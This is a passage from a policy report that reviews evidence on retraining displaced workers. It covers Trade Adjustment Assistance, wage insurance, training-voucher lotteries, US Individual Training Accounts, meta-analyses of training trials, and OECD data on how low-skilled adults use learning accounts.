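Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 per cent of workers and strict ones approve 50 per cent, and the workers assigned to lenient investigators later earn an average of $2,000 a year more. If the two groups differ only in their approval rates, the whole gap comes from the additional 20 per cent of workers who were approved. Those workers gained an average of $2,000 / 0.20 = $10,000 a year.

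The method works only if lenient investigators did not receive workers with better prospects. Supervisors sometimes considered an investigator's experience with an industry when assigning cases, so Hyman compared cases within narrowly defined industries and adjusted for that experience. After these adjustments, leniency was almost unrelated to workers' characteristics. The estimated effect on earnings before the layoffs was also close to zero, as it should be if the method works.

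Using employment records from 1990 to 2011, Hyman followed nearly 300,000 workers from 24 states and the District of Columbia. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. A later version of the paper for the Census Bureau, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), gives the same main results.

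The annual advantage shrank steadily and had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the workers had learned skills that employers wanted only for a while. Trainees' most common target occupations between 2001 and 2007 included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. Gains did not fade in states where training lasted longer, which fits this explanation. But states with longer courses may differ in other ways, and the gap may also have closed because untrained workers slowly found better jobs.

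Hyman also estimated the return to society. Taxes discourage some useful activity, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. The programme returned 9.1 per cent a year if that additional cost is 25 cents, and nothing if it is 75 cents. The programme could therefore be worthwhile, but the additional tax that workers paid on their higher earnings did not cover its cost.

### Which workers the estimate describes

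Hyman's result applies to workers in doubtful cases, where one investigator would have approved the petition and another would have denied it. If a plant had plainly moved to Mexico, even a strict investigator would approve the petition, so comparing investigators cannot measure the programme's effect on that plant's workers. About 80 per cent of workers had an investigator who approved between 20 and 80 per cent of cases, which suggests to Hyman that doubtful cases were common. He found no significant difference in the effect between industries more and less exposed to trade.

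The sample has other limits. To match petitions to employment records reliably, Hyman kept only plants with a distinct name or address, and he describes these plants as typical of rural, stand-alone factories. The sample also omits Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, which had many applicants.

The estimate's size also calls for some caution. Averaged over years two to ten, the gain was $10,256 a year, or 38 per cent of what these workers had earned before the layoff. (That would add up to more than $50,000, but the ten-year total counts missing earnings records as zero.) The average includes everyone covered by an approval, even people who never used the programme. If half of them used it and the other half gained nothing, users would have gained about $20,500 a year on average, or three quarters of their old pay. That is far more than the 7 to 10 per cent that a year of community college added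 in Washington State. Long income support and more time in work may explain some of the difference, but a gain that large is hard to attribute to training alone.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

Schochet and colleagues followed workers for four years and Hyman for ten, but this difference explains at most part of their disagreement. Hyman's workers were already ahead soon after a two-year course would have ended, at a stage when participants in Schochet and colleagues' evaluation were still thousands of dollars behind.

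The recession explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. It fell in the middle of the four years that Schochet and colleagues studied, while Hyman's records cover two decades, so a single bad period affects the result less.

Selection bias could also explain much of the gap between participants and the comparison group. Workers who found a job within a few weeks had little reason to join the programme, so participants may have been those already struggling. Matching on age and previous pay would not remove that difference. About 83 per cent of participants used up their ordinary unemployment benefit, compared with 45 per cent of the comparison group. When Schochet and colleagues compared only people who had used it up, participants were more likely to have a job by the end of the fourth year, and the difference in earnings disappeared. They regard this as the most favourable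 plausible estimate, because the promise of training may have led some people to stay on benefits.

Another check counts against this explanation. The researchers combined participants with eligible workers who had not taken part and compared the whole group with similar ineligible workers, so the decision to participate no longer mattered. The effects on employment and earnings were still negative but about half as large, as expected if only half the group had used the programme. Much of the result must therefore have a cause other than the choice to join. It could be the programme itself, the recession, or worse prospects among workers from industries that imports had damaged. The researchers tried to allow for declining industries, and their estimates barely changed.

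Hyman's estimate of the effect of approval depended heavily on the comparison used. Directly comparing approved and denied workers made approval look harmful, with a loss of $964 a year, but using the investigators' leniency gave a gain of more than $10,000. Approved plants differed from denied ones, and Hyman found that the direction of the difference varied by industry. For example, approved textile workers had been earning less than denied ones, while approved workers in car parts had been earning more.

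Hyman's evidence is more convincing on selection bias because a worker's job prospects could not affect which investigator was free. The result makes it hard to argue that long retraining never pays for displaced workers. It does not show that the typical participant gained $50,000, and the other evaluation gives good reason to doubt that older workers benefited much.

The two studies also differ on whether the programme helped people move. Hyman found that approved workers in areas of high unemployment were about 20 percentage points more likely to leave their local labour market and 28 percentage points more likely to change industry. Schochet and colleagues found very small effects on moving home. Both found that workers changed industry more, so the programme seems to have helped some people leave declining industries.

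### Wage insurance for workers over 50

Retraining had the weakest results among older workers, and the programme offered some of them wage insurance as an alternative, which pays part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one. Under the 2002 law, a worker aged 50 or over who found a job within 26 weeks could receive half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

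Few people claimed wage insurance at first. State officials told D'Amico and Schochet that workers and staff often had not heard of it, that many workers could not find a job by the deadline, and that claimants had to give up training and extended income support. In 2009 Congress removed the deadline and allowed people to switch to wage insurance after starting a course.

The age limit on wage insurance made it possible to measure its effect. Displaced workers aged 49 and 50 have much the same prospects, but only the 50-year-olds could claim it. Leibenluft summarises a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared people just above and just below the limit. Access to wage insurance raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 per cent during the two years after displacement, but the effect then faded to zero. Access also raised earnings by $18,000 over four years. The government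 recovered more in revenue than it spent, even before counting savings on other programmes such as disability insurance.

Wage insurance brought people back to work sooner, perhaps because it pays them only once they have a job, whereas extended unemployment benefits pay them while they are out of work. It also spares older workers two years without wages. The evidence is strongest for people close to 50 and does not establish how the payments would affect someone aged 30 or 62. Wage insurance also provides no training, so it is of little use to workers whom no employer wants to hire at a reasonable wage.

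### The programme since 2022

The programme's legal authority expired on 30 June 2022, the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in September 2022. The Department of Labor could no longer approve new groups of workers and was left with a backlog of petitions. Workers it had already approved could still receive help. The second Trump administration has proposed winding up what remains of the programme.

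In *U.S. layoffs are up for four consecutive years*, Gresser (2026) called on the next Congress to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance. Leibenluft notes that politicians, academics and AI companies have cited the programme as a model for helping people who lose their jobs to AI.

In March 2026 supporters in Congress put forward a bill to bring back Trade Adjustment Assistance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would restore the rules in force on 30 June 2021 and repeal the "snapback", a clause in a 2015 law that returned the programme to narrower rules the next day. It would also let a single worker file a petition, which would help people in small workplaces or scattered layoffs. But help would still require a petition and depend on an official decision about why workers had lost their jobs.

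## Controlled studies of training vouchers and retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for courses and also replaced part of people's income, so its evaluations cannot show the effect of training money alone. Several governments have tested this effect more directly by giving the money to people chosen by lottery. In these trials, recipients took more training, although much of the money paid for courses they would have taken anyway. The evidence that the additional training raises pay is much weaker.

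### Does the money lead to more training?

Employers have little reason to teach skills that workers would use elsewhere. Baiocco (2020), in *The state of play of evidence*, a paper for the European Commission, points out that this is a particular problem in declining industries, where people need to prepare for work their employer does not do. Giving workers money for training directly should solve this, but Baiocco warns that schemes that rely on people's own initiative tend to favour the well educated unless governments design them for other groups.

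For *The impact of training vouchers on low-skilled workers*, Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink (2014) gave randomly chosen low-skilled workers in the Netherlands a €1,000 training voucher and compared them with a control group that received none. Over two years, about 45 per cent of the control group took training. The vouchers raised participation by almost 20 percentage points, a large effect for a group that usually trains little.

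Almost 60 per cent of the vouchers used still went on deadweight, meaning training that recipients would have taken anyway. The two results are consistent if about half of the recipients used their voucher. Of every 100 recipients, 50 would then have used one, 20 for training they would otherwise have missed and 30 for training they would have taken anyway. At that rate, each additional trainee costs the state €2,500.

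The vouchers also changed what people studied. Recipients moved towards general training, which is useful to many employers, as Baiocco's argument would predict.

A Swiss trial had a weaker response. In 2006, about 2,400 adults drawn from the national labour force survey received vouchers worth between 200 and 1,500 francs, without knowing they were part of an experiment. Fewer than one in five used them. *The impact of an adult education voucher program* (Schwerdt, Messer, Woessmann and Wolter, 2012) found that people with little education were the least likely to use them. The Dutch trial avoided this problem by offering vouchers only to low-skilled workers.

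Canada tested a savings account called learn$ave on people with low incomes. For every dollar that participants saved for education or starting a small business, the government added three, up to C$4,500, so someone who saved C$1,500 would have C$6,000 to spend. One group received only the matched savings, a second also received intensive counselling, mostly about money, and a control group received neither.

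According to Broecke, the savings offer alone raised enrolment in education by 6.6 percentage points, and the offer with counselling raised it by 8.2. Almost all of the increase was in higher education, where programme completion rose by 5 to 6 points. Enrolment in individual short courses did not rise.

That pattern matters because most learning accounts pay for short courses. A grant of several thousand dollars seems able to get some people onto longer programmes, which are more likely to raise their earnings. But only 2,388 people took part in learn$ave between 2001 and 2008. Recruiting through local charities worked badly, and some people stayed away because the lottery could place them in the control group. Participants were willing and able to save, which is hard for someone who has just lost their wages.

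Elsewhere, estimates of deadweight come from asking users what they would have done without the subsidy. In Geneva, which gives residents a yearly training voucher, 86 per cent of users surveyed in the winter of 2005–06 were already planning to train when they heard of the scheme. About two thirds of the rest, or 9 per cent of all users, said the voucher had motivated them. An audit of Upper Austria's Bildungskonto (education account) for 2005 to 2008 found that 63 per cent of users would have trained anyway.

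| Scheme | Type of evidence | Would have trained anyway | Grants paid per additional trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, Individual Learning Accounts | User survey | 62% | 2.6 |
| Singapore, SkillsFuture Credit | User survey | 45.5–72.4%, by type of work | 1.8–3.6 |
| Geneva, yearly voucher | User survey | 86–91% | 7–11 |
| Upper Austria, Bildungskonto | Audit | 63% | 2.7 |
| Netherlands, €1,000 voucher | Lottery | almost 60% | 2.5 |

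The last column divides 1 by the share of users who would not have trained without the grant. Geneva's figures are probably too pessimistic, because people who intend to take a course often never take it. The Dutch estimate comes from a lottery, so it does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, and it is close to most of the survey results. It is therefore reasonable to expect more than half of an ordinary voucher budget to pay for training that would have happened anyway.

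A scheme's design can make this worse. Bildungskonto users could claim the subsidy only after finishing a course, which excluded anyone who could not pay the full fee in advance. Those people would have been the most likely to train because of the subsidy.

Some of the additional training also has little to do with work. The Flemish employment service found in 2008 that 60 per cent of its training vouchers had paid for courses irrelevant to the labour market, such as cooking classes.

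### Does the additional training raise pay?

Schwerdt and colleagues found that the Swiss vouchers had no significant average effect on earnings or employment one year after they were issued. The Dutch vouchers had no significant effect on monthly wages either.

These results rule out large gains but not small ones. If a voucher gets 10 more people in every 100 to take a course, and the course raises each person's pay by 5 per cent, the group's average pay rises by only half a per cent, because the voucher doesn't change how much the other 90 train. A gain of that size can easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences in pay between two groups of a few thousand people. Even in the Dutch trial, where training rose by 20 percentage points, a 5 per cent gain for each additional trainee would have raised average pay by 1 per cent.

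The average may also hide differences between groups. In the Swiss trial, people with little education seemed to benefit most from the training, although they were the least likely to use the voucher. Schwerdt and colleagues therefore doubt that vouchers open to everyone do much for people's careers. The finding supports schemes limited to less-educated people, but only tentatively, because fewer than 500 people used a Swiss voucher and only some of them had little education.

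The Dutch trial covered people in work and the Swiss trial covered adults in general, so neither focused on displaced workers. General skills might be most valuable to someone who later loses a job, and a follow-up of one or two years would mostly miss that benefit. But the Dutch vouchers did not make people more likely to change jobs, which is a reason to doubt that workers in threatened occupations will use an account to leave before being laid off.

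### Individual Training Accounts

The United States gives training vouchers, called Individual Training Accounts, to many people who have lost their jobs. Job centres issue them under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), the main US law funding job-search help and training. The accounts began under its predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Both laws set aside funding for "dislocated workers", the official American term for displaced workers.

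Jobseekers must first show staff that they are eligible and need training. They then choose a course from a state list of approved providers, and the job centre pays the provider up to a local limit. Nobody has a right to an account, and the number available depends on how much money Congress provides. The federal government divides the money among the states according to their population, labour force and, for displaced workers, share of national unemployment.

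The accounts reach few people. In 2016 they went to 1.2 per cent of unemployed people in Michigan and 0.6 per cent in Washington State. The number of recipients had grown after the 2009 stimulus law provided extra money, but funding later fell below its pre-recession level.

Courses are often longer than those in other voucher schemes. In the 2016–17 budget year, training for displaced workers lasted an average of 29 weeks in Michigan and 22 in Washington State. Michigan's popular courses for nursing assistants and truck drivers took only 2 to 10 weeks.

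In the early 2000s the Department of Labor tested how much freedom account holders should have. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 8,000 people who were eligible for training to one of three groups:

- **Structured choice.** Counselling was compulsory, and counsellors were supposed to steer people towards courses with a high return. They could adjust the grant to the person's needs, up to about $8,000 in most places.
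- **Guided choice.** Counselling was compulsory but less directive, and each person received a fixed, usually smaller grant.
- **Maximum choice.** Each person received the same fixed grant and could have counselling on request.

Broecke reports that the initial follow-up found no significant differences between the groups in employment, hours or earnings. Few people asked for counselling when it was optional. Compulsory counselling led people to consider a wider range of courses, but it also delayed their training and deterred some from using an account. People in the structured group paid less of their own money and took longer courses.

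In *Improving the Effectiveness of Individual Training Accounts*, Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano (2011) followed up with the participants six to eight years after the lottery and found signs that the structured group was earning more than the guided group. The larger grants and longer courses are a more likely explanation than the counsellors, who in practice were reluctant to overrule anyone's choice. That would fit the Canadian finding that larger sums lead to more substantial education.

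The trial gives some support to letting workers choose their own training, because those with the most freedom did about as well as those who had to see a counsellor first. But all three groups had already passed a job centre's checks and could use only approved providers. France's app, which sells thousands of courses directly to the public, gives people far more opportunities to choose badly. The trial also gave everyone access to an account, so it cannot show whether having one is better than having none.

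### The national trial of the Workforce Investment Act

A later, larger trial came closer to answering that question. Researchers chose 28 local areas at random to represent the country, and between 2011 and 2013 they assigned jobseekers in the act's adult and dislocated worker programmes to three levels of service. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings and self-help materials. A second could also get individual help from staff, and a third could get all of this plus money for training. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of offering training money.

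Individual help from staff raised earnings. Offering training money on top of it produced no further gain over 30 months.

*Federal Job Training Fails Again*, by the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, cites a May 2016 report from this evaluation as proof that the main federal training programmes were ineffective. The criticism is fair for the training money during the period studied, but it overlooks the benefit of staff help, which the same programmes provided and which costs far less than a course.

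The trial measured the effect of *offering* people money for training, and many of those offered it did not train. Barnow and Smith cite an earlier analysis of the act's records for 2002 to 2005, which found that only 46.6 per cent of adults leaving the programme had received classroom training, with shares ranging from 14 to 96 per cent across states. In the trial, some people without access to the programme's training money found courses and grants elsewhere. Both facts narrow the difference in training between the groups, so the effect of a course on someone who would not otherwise have taken it could be larger than the trial's result suggests.

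Thirty months is also a short follow-up for a course that may last a year. Trainees in Schochet and colleagues' evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance were still far behind at that point. The national trial therefore does not rule out a later gain, but it gives no reason to assume one.

### What 56 American trials show

*An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining* (2026), by the independent researcher David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, is the most recent attempt to combine such results. It covers 56 randomised American studies. According to Anthropic, being offered training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. The cost was about $13,000 per person. The news site Workshift gives slightly lower averages from the full report, about two points and $800.

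In other words, for every 100 people offered training, two or three more have a job than would have had one anyway. If the gain in earnings lasts, it takes 13 years to equal the cost, or about 17 if future gains are discounted at 3 per cent a year. A trainee aged 55 probably will not work that long. Roodman and Massenkoff estimate that governments recover more than half of their spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and that the programmes roughly break even for society as a whole.

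These gains are small mainly because the investment is small. At the 7 per cent return that Jacobson and colleagues assume for ordinary schooling, $13,000 should produce about $910 a year, which is close to what the trials found. Their 7 per cent also has to cover the wages people give up while they study, so the true return on the training is somewhat lower. But the displaced man in their example had lost $5,000 a year, so an additional $1,000 would replace a fifth of his loss, and less after inflation.

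The average also covers programmes with very different results. Job Corps, a large federal programme for young people, had essentially no effect. A few sector programmes, which train people for jobs in one high-demand industry, raised pay by several times the average amount. Attempts to copy them have often failed.

Reviews that look beyond the United States also find modest benefits. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 40 programmes that taught skills to unemployed people. On average, the programmes raised the chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points, almost exactly the American figure. They raised wages by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much pay normally varies. What Works Growth's *Employment training* (2016), a British review of 71 evaluations, found that training helped in about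 half of them and that on-the-job training did better than classroom courses.

Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues (2025), in *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?*, reviewed 102 randomised programmes from around the world. The median vocational training programme raised earnings by 7.7 per cent compared with the control group. Wage subsidies and public jobs had a median effect of 16.7 per cent, while help with finding a job had almost none. Training programmes tended to do better if they coached participants individually, paid them while they learned or prepared them for a particular industry or occupation. An ordinary learning account offers none of these, although Singapore does pay a training allowance.

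The finding on job-search help seems to conflict with the American trial, in which help from staff worked and training money did not. But the two results are not quite comparable, because the worldwide category includes job fairs and CV-writing workshops, and many of the programmes operated in much poorer countries. The contrast is a good reason not to apply an average from one set of programmes to a different kind of worker elsewhere.

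Studies also disagree about whether programmes work better in a strong or a weak economy. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that programmes did better when unemployment was low and the economy was growing. Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, summarised more than 200 studies, many of them European and not randomised, and found that programmes were more likely to show a benefit in a recession. Both results are plausible. Trainees need vacancies when they finish, but people who study during a recession give up less because they would have struggled to find work anyway. A course that starts in a recession and ends in a recovery might have both advantages. If AI permanently removed many jobs, trainees could face high unemployment both when they start a course and when they finish it.

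Card and colleagues also found that the average effect of these programmes was close to zero at first and grew two to three years after they ended, particularly for programmes that built skills. This makes the short follow-ups in the Swiss and Dutch voucher trials seem a greater weakness.

### How far the averages apply to displaced workers

Most people in the 56 American trials had never had a well-paid job to lose. Workshift reports that they were mainly young or low-income jobseekers who trained as nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders in courses averaging six months. Roodman and Massenkoff left out community colleges and apprenticeships, two of the main routes to a longer qualification.

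A job as a nursing aide may be a step up for a young person who has been earning little, but a 50-year-old machinist who used to earn twice an aide's pay would be worse off in it. Roodman and Massenkoff caution that even the best programmes were not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes.

Direct comparisons show the same pattern. In The Nation's *When Workplace Training Programs Actually Hinder Workers*, the public policy researcher Carolyn Heinrich says that training tends to help disadvantaged workers more than it helps people displaced from established careers. The control groups may explain part of the difference. Displaced workers have experience and references, so many in the control group will find a reasonable job while the trainees are still in class.

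One of the few randomized trials limited to displaced workers took place at three sites in Texas in the mid-1980s. It offered help finding a job and, for some participants, classroom training. The job-search help got people back to work sooner, but adding training brought no clear further gain. The Workforce Investment Act trial produced much the same result almost thirty years later with a broader group of jobseekers.

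Such lotteries are rare, so most evidence on displaced workers comes from comparisons without random assignment. Economists have distrusted these comparisons since the 1980s, when researchers found that their results often differed from those of randomised trials of the same programmes. Better data may have reduced the problem. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) applied machine learning to tax records for all American adults to predict what each trainee would have earned without training. Their estimates closely matched the results of 37 randomised trials, and the typical error was 60 per cent smaller than with older methods. They also found that the same programme could have very different effects in different places and years.

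Their check covered training programmes in general, so it does not guarantee that a comparison of displaced workers will be accurate, but it makes careful studies based on long work histories more credible than before.

Leung and Pei (2023) used such records to study unemployed people in Ohio. They point out that evaluations of government training programmes cover only one narrow way of gaining skills, since many people enrol at a public college after losing a job. They matched those who enrolled with similar unemployed people who did not. The students earned less than the others for the first two years, but about 6 per cent more three to four years after enrolling. The people who gained had mostly moved to a new industry, particularly health care.

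That gain is similar to the one in Washington State in the 1990s, where a year of study added 7 to 10 per cent. A learning account could help pay for this kind of course, but the Ohio students also had to manage two years of lower earnings.

### Workers from jobs exposed to trade and automation

The most encouraging results for people in declining occupations come from Denmark. The Rockwool Foundation's *Classroom training assists jobseekers exposed to globalisation to find their way back* summarises research by Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen. Danish job centres assign unemployed people to caseworkers more or less by chance, and some caseworkers send far more of them to classroom training than others do. The researchers used these differences as Hyman used the differences between lenient and strict investigators.

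Classroom training raised employment by about 25 per cent two years after the job loss. If 40 of every 100 similar people would have been working without training, 50 would be working with it. The gain was larger for people whose old jobs were exposed to offshoring, and training helped people change occupation. A simple comparison of trainees with other jobseekers would have missed the benefit, because caseworkers tended to send people to training whose prospects were already poorer.

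This effect is much larger than the American average, but it may not hold everywhere. It applies to people whose training depended on which caseworker they had. The caseworkers also chose or approved the training, whereas the holder of a learning account decides alone. Finally, the study concerns offshoring rather than automation. Many tasks that firms can offshore are also routine ones that machines can do, but a job moved abroad still exists, and its skills may still be in demand at another Danish firm.

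In *Automation, unemployment, and the role of labor market training*, Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer (2021) studied automation using almost two decades of Austrian administrative records. Unemployed people at higher risk of automation were less likely to find a new job, and this disadvantage grew over time. But those who did find work tended to get better-paid and more stable jobs than similar workers had in earlier years. Automation seems to have left fewer jobs for these workers but improved the ones that remained.

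Training provided through the Austrian employment service counteracted the fall in people's chances of finding work. This favourable result is the closest there is to direct evidence on retraining workers whose jobs machines can do. However, it covers only whether people found jobs, which they can do without regaining their old wage. The employment service also had a say in who trained and in what, so the result is better evidence on training arranged by an agency than on individual learning accounts.

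The Austrian records also come from before generative AI, when automation mostly affected routine work and retrained workers could move to tasks that computers did badly. But *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found that American trainees under WIOA rarely moved into work less exposed to automation.

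## Did the schemes reach displaced low-skilled workers?

Of the four national schemes, only Trade Adjustment Assistance certainly reached displaced workers, because it admitted nobody else. The three account schemes were open to people whether or not they had lost a job, and their published figures do not show how many users had lost one. In the table, "no data" means there appears to be no published figure.

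| | UK, Individual Learning Accounts | France, Compte Personnel de Formation | Singapore, SkillsFuture Credit | US, Trade Adjustment Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | Almost anyone aged 19 or over | Anyone aged 16 or over in work or looking for it, but only work earns credit | Citizens aged 25 or over | Workers laid off because of foreign trade |
| Job loss a condition? | No | No | No | Yes |
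| Users with few qualifications | 16% had none | 14% had lower secondary education at most; 35% were below the baccalauréat (2024) | No data | No data for participants; roughly 20% of workers named in petitions had not finished high school |
| Users out of work | No data | 42% of courses (2025) | No data | All had lost a job |
| Typical length of training | No data | 79 hours (2025) | No data | 49 weeks |
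| Income support during training | None from the account | None from the account, though many jobseekers drew benefits | None from the credit; since 2025, a separate allowance for some people aged 40 and over | Up to two years |
| Users displaced by automation | No data | No data | No data | No data |

The education figures rest on different definitions, so they cannot rank the schemes.

Even the American programme has no figure in the last row, because its investigators looked only for the effects of foreign trade. Figures for low-skilled or unemployed users are not a substitute, because these groups only partly overlap with workers displaced by automation. For example, a cleaner with no qualifications may have a secure job, and a machinist replaced by a robot may be highly skilled.

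France identifies people dismissed for economic reasons. They can sign an agreement that entitles them to more intensive retraining help than other jobseekers get, according to the OECD's *Making adult learning systems future‑ready for all*. But that programme is separate from the Compte Personnel de Formation, whose published figures count these people only as jobseekers.

The OECD also used surveys from 2012 and 2015 to study the groups separately. It counted people as low-skilled if they scored at the bottom of a literacy test, and as displaced if they were unemployed and their last employer had dismissed them for economic reasons. It estimated the risk of automation from the tasks in people's current jobs. Low-skilled adults were 40 percentage points less likely to train than high-skilled ones, and workers in jobs at high risk of automation were 30 points less likely to train than those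 in less exposed jobs.

Displaced adults were 13.5 percentage points less likely to train than employees of similar age, schooling and literacy. The gap was the same for other unemployed people, which suggests that unemployment limits access to training more than its cause does. But the OECD's definition of displacement leaves out people who have already found a worse job, and it includes job losses from every economic cause, not only automation.

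### Comparing users with the population

In 2024, less-educated workers used the French account roughly in proportion to their share of private-sector employees. About 55 per cent of users who were in work and whose education was known had the baccalauréat or less, compared with 56 per cent of private-sector employees.

France's career transition programme, the Projet de Transition Professionnelle, had a share of 69 per cent. Dividing each group's share of users by its share of employees shows how much more or less likely the less educated were to take part:

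account: (55 / 56) / (45 / 44) ≈ 0.96

career transition programme: (69 / 56) / (31 / 44) ≈ 1.75

Less-educated employees were about as likely as others to use the account, and 75 per cent more likely to use the career transition programme. Their slightly lower use of the account may not be a real difference, because the account's working users include civil servants and self-employed people as well as employees.

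The OECD's *Who is missing out?* reports from a 2023 survey that graduates across the OECD are 35 percentage points more likely to take job-related training than adults who did not finish upper secondary school. Use of the French account is unusually even by comparison, although driving lessons make up nearly a quarter of its courses.

The training gap between graduates and the least educated has narrowed by an average of 8 points since the previous survey, which most countries took part in around 2012. In most countries, it narrowed mainly because highly educated people trained less, rather than because the least educated trained more.

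Among the three countries with accounts, the training gap between the least educated and other adults narrowed by more than 10 points in France and widened by 7 in England. In Singapore, the gap between adults with low and high literacy fell by at least 30 points between 2015 and 2023, although older Singaporeans still train far less than younger ones. France and Singapore ran their accounts during these years, but they also changed much else, and the mix of people in each group shifted. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the accounts.

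### Why low-skilled adults train less

Participation in training varies much more with skill level than with employment status. In the 2023 survey, 23 per cent of adults with the weakest literacy had taken job-related training in the past year, compared with 61 per cent of those with the strongest. The figures for unemployed and employed people were 36 and 43 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from employers, because most adult learning takes place at work and low-skilled jobs offer less of it. The OECD found that workers in skilled occupations were 22 percentage points more likely to train than cleaners, kitchen assistants and others in elementary jobs, even after accounting for age, sex, social background, education and pay.

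Employers often help staff adjust to new machines. Among workers who reported a major change in machinery at their workplace in the previous three years, 74 per cent in Singapore, 73 per cent in the United States and 71 per cent in England had received training at their employer's expense. In France only 46 per cent had, according to the OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* Workers who lose their jobs to new machines do not get this training.

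The survey also asked people who had wanted to train, or to train more, what had stopped them. According to the OECD's *Helping adults overcome barriers to training*, the main reason was lack of time because of work for 29 per cent, lack of time because of family for 18 per cent, cost for 13 per cent and lack of employer support for 5 per cent.

These answers come from people who already wanted to learn. About half of all adults neither train nor want to. Only 15 per cent of those who did not finish upper secondary school reported any barrier, compared with 30 per cent of graduates. If 13 per cent of that 15 per cent named cost, then cost was the main obstacle for about 2 in 100 of the least-educated adults. Less-educated people name cost somewhat more often than others, but even at the 16.6 per cent the OECD reports for Canada, the share would be 2.5 in 100.

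Money does matter. In the Dutch lottery, a €1,000 voucher raised training among low-skilled workers by almost 20 percentage points, about ten times what this calculation would predict. People who say they have no interest in training may have ruled it out because they assume they can't afford it, and an actual offer can change their minds. The Dutch workers were also easier to reach than many, since nearly half of the control group trained without a voucher.

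Displaced workers seem to face different obstacles from low-skilled people in work. In the older surveys, cost was the main barrier for displaced and other unemployed adults, who presumably had more time. The French figures fit this pattern. In 2023, courses that jobseekers took through their accounts averaged 89 hours, compared with 49 for employees. A learning account therefore addresses cost, the barrier displaced workers report most often, provided they have enough credit.

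Fees are only part of the cost of training. Low-paid workers often cannot afford childcare or unpaid time off, and they have little power to insist on training leave. The OECD notes that training does not always lead low-skilled people to better-paid work. Someone who turns down a course may therefore be right that it would not leave them better off financially.

Weak basic skills make an account harder to use. Adults at the lowest level of the literacy test can find information on a page and understand short texts, but they struggle with longer ones. In France and Singapore, account holders must choose among thousands of courses. In the older surveys, among adults who wanted to train, 11 per cent of the low-skilled and 8 per cent of displaced workers said they lacked the prerequisites.

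Even among graduates, people with weaker problem-solving skills train less. The OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?* reports that 74 per cent of graduates with the strongest skills had trained, compared with 42 per cent of those with the weakest. A scheme that identifies low-skilled people only by their qualifications will miss some who need help.

People with little education also report less help in finding a course. Among adults interested in learning, 13.4 per cent of the least educated said that a lack of support from public services held them back, compared with 6.1 per cent of graduates.

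### What narrows the gap

The OECD advises governments to combine accounts with career guidance, outreach and paid leave, because money alone may not bring in under-represented groups. The concern is reasonable, but few studies have measured whether these additions work, and the OECD itself says that information on evaluation is often scarce.

The best evidence on guidance is discouraging. Compulsory counselling brought no clear early gain in the American trial of Individual Training Accounts, and intensive counselling added little to the effect of matched savings in Canada's learn$ave trial. Neither trial was limited to people with weak literacy, who might benefit more from guidance.

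From 2015 to 2018, a European project called GOAL developed guidance services for adults who had not finished upper secondary school in countries including Iceland, Lithuania and the Netherlands. Its evaluators concluded that counsellors must adapt their advice to each person, and that working with other organisations helps counsellors deal with a wider range of problems but takes time and money. These findings are useful for running a guidance service, but they do not show how many more people trained because of it.

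Outreach seems to work better when someone approaches people in person. The OECD found that public awareness campaigns have often failed to reach low-skilled adults. In England's pilots, community organisations recruited a higher proportion of people without qualifications, but slowly. British trade unions trained workplace representatives to encourage colleagues to learn, and their programme reached about 250,000 workers a year. Evaluators found that unions could help connect employers with low-skilled staff. This approach cannot reach workers after their workplace has closed, but it could reach them before then.

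Brussels took information to jobseekers in parks and public squares through a mobile centre called Formtruck. It went out about 20 times a year, but nobody had evaluated whether it worked.

The case for larger credits is stronger, since Broecke (2023) warns that small ones limit both participation and course length. Less-educated people may need more money because they choose longer courses, as they did under STAP, a Dutch voucher scheme. France gives its least-qualified workers a higher yearly credit. It is unknown whether this gets more of them to train, but the share of less-educated users still fell after 2022.

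Paid leave replaces some lost wages, but it can still favour people who are already doing well. Austria introduced educational leave in 1998, with an allowance usually equal to 55 per cent of previous net income. An evaluation published in 2023 found that it mostly benefited people who were secure in the labour market and had limited effects on employment and wages. The government then abolished the leave in that form and began discussing a replacement for low-skilled adults, according to the OECD's *What can be done?*.

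Since 2022, Sweden has offered people aged 27 to 62 who have worked for at least eight years a grant of up to 80 per cent of their salary for 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants must have worked in at least 12 of the previous 24 months, so a recently displaced worker can qualify. But early research suggests that the scheme may not be reaching the people most affected by structural change.

France's career transition programme did reach less-educated workers, perhaps because it replaces all of a low-paid worker's wages, whereas the Austrian allowance replaced little more than half. The French committees also select applicants, so the higher replacement rate may not explain the whole difference.

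Subsidising employers is another way to reach people who would never open an account. Germany's WeGebAU programme paid small and medium-sized firms to train low-skilled and older staff. Evaluators found that participants spent more time employed afterwards, but that the training had no effect on their wages. The programme may have helped people keep their jobs, but it offers little evidence about workers who have lost theirs.

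### Universal or targeted accounts

The main advantage of a universal account for workers threatened by automation is that they can enrol without proving why they need help, whether the cause is automation, foreign competition or poor management. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, an official had to establish why the jobs had gone, which took time and left some workers without help. Account holders also do not have to present themselves as failures to get help. This may matter to people who did badly at school, although it is hard to say how many the stigma deters.

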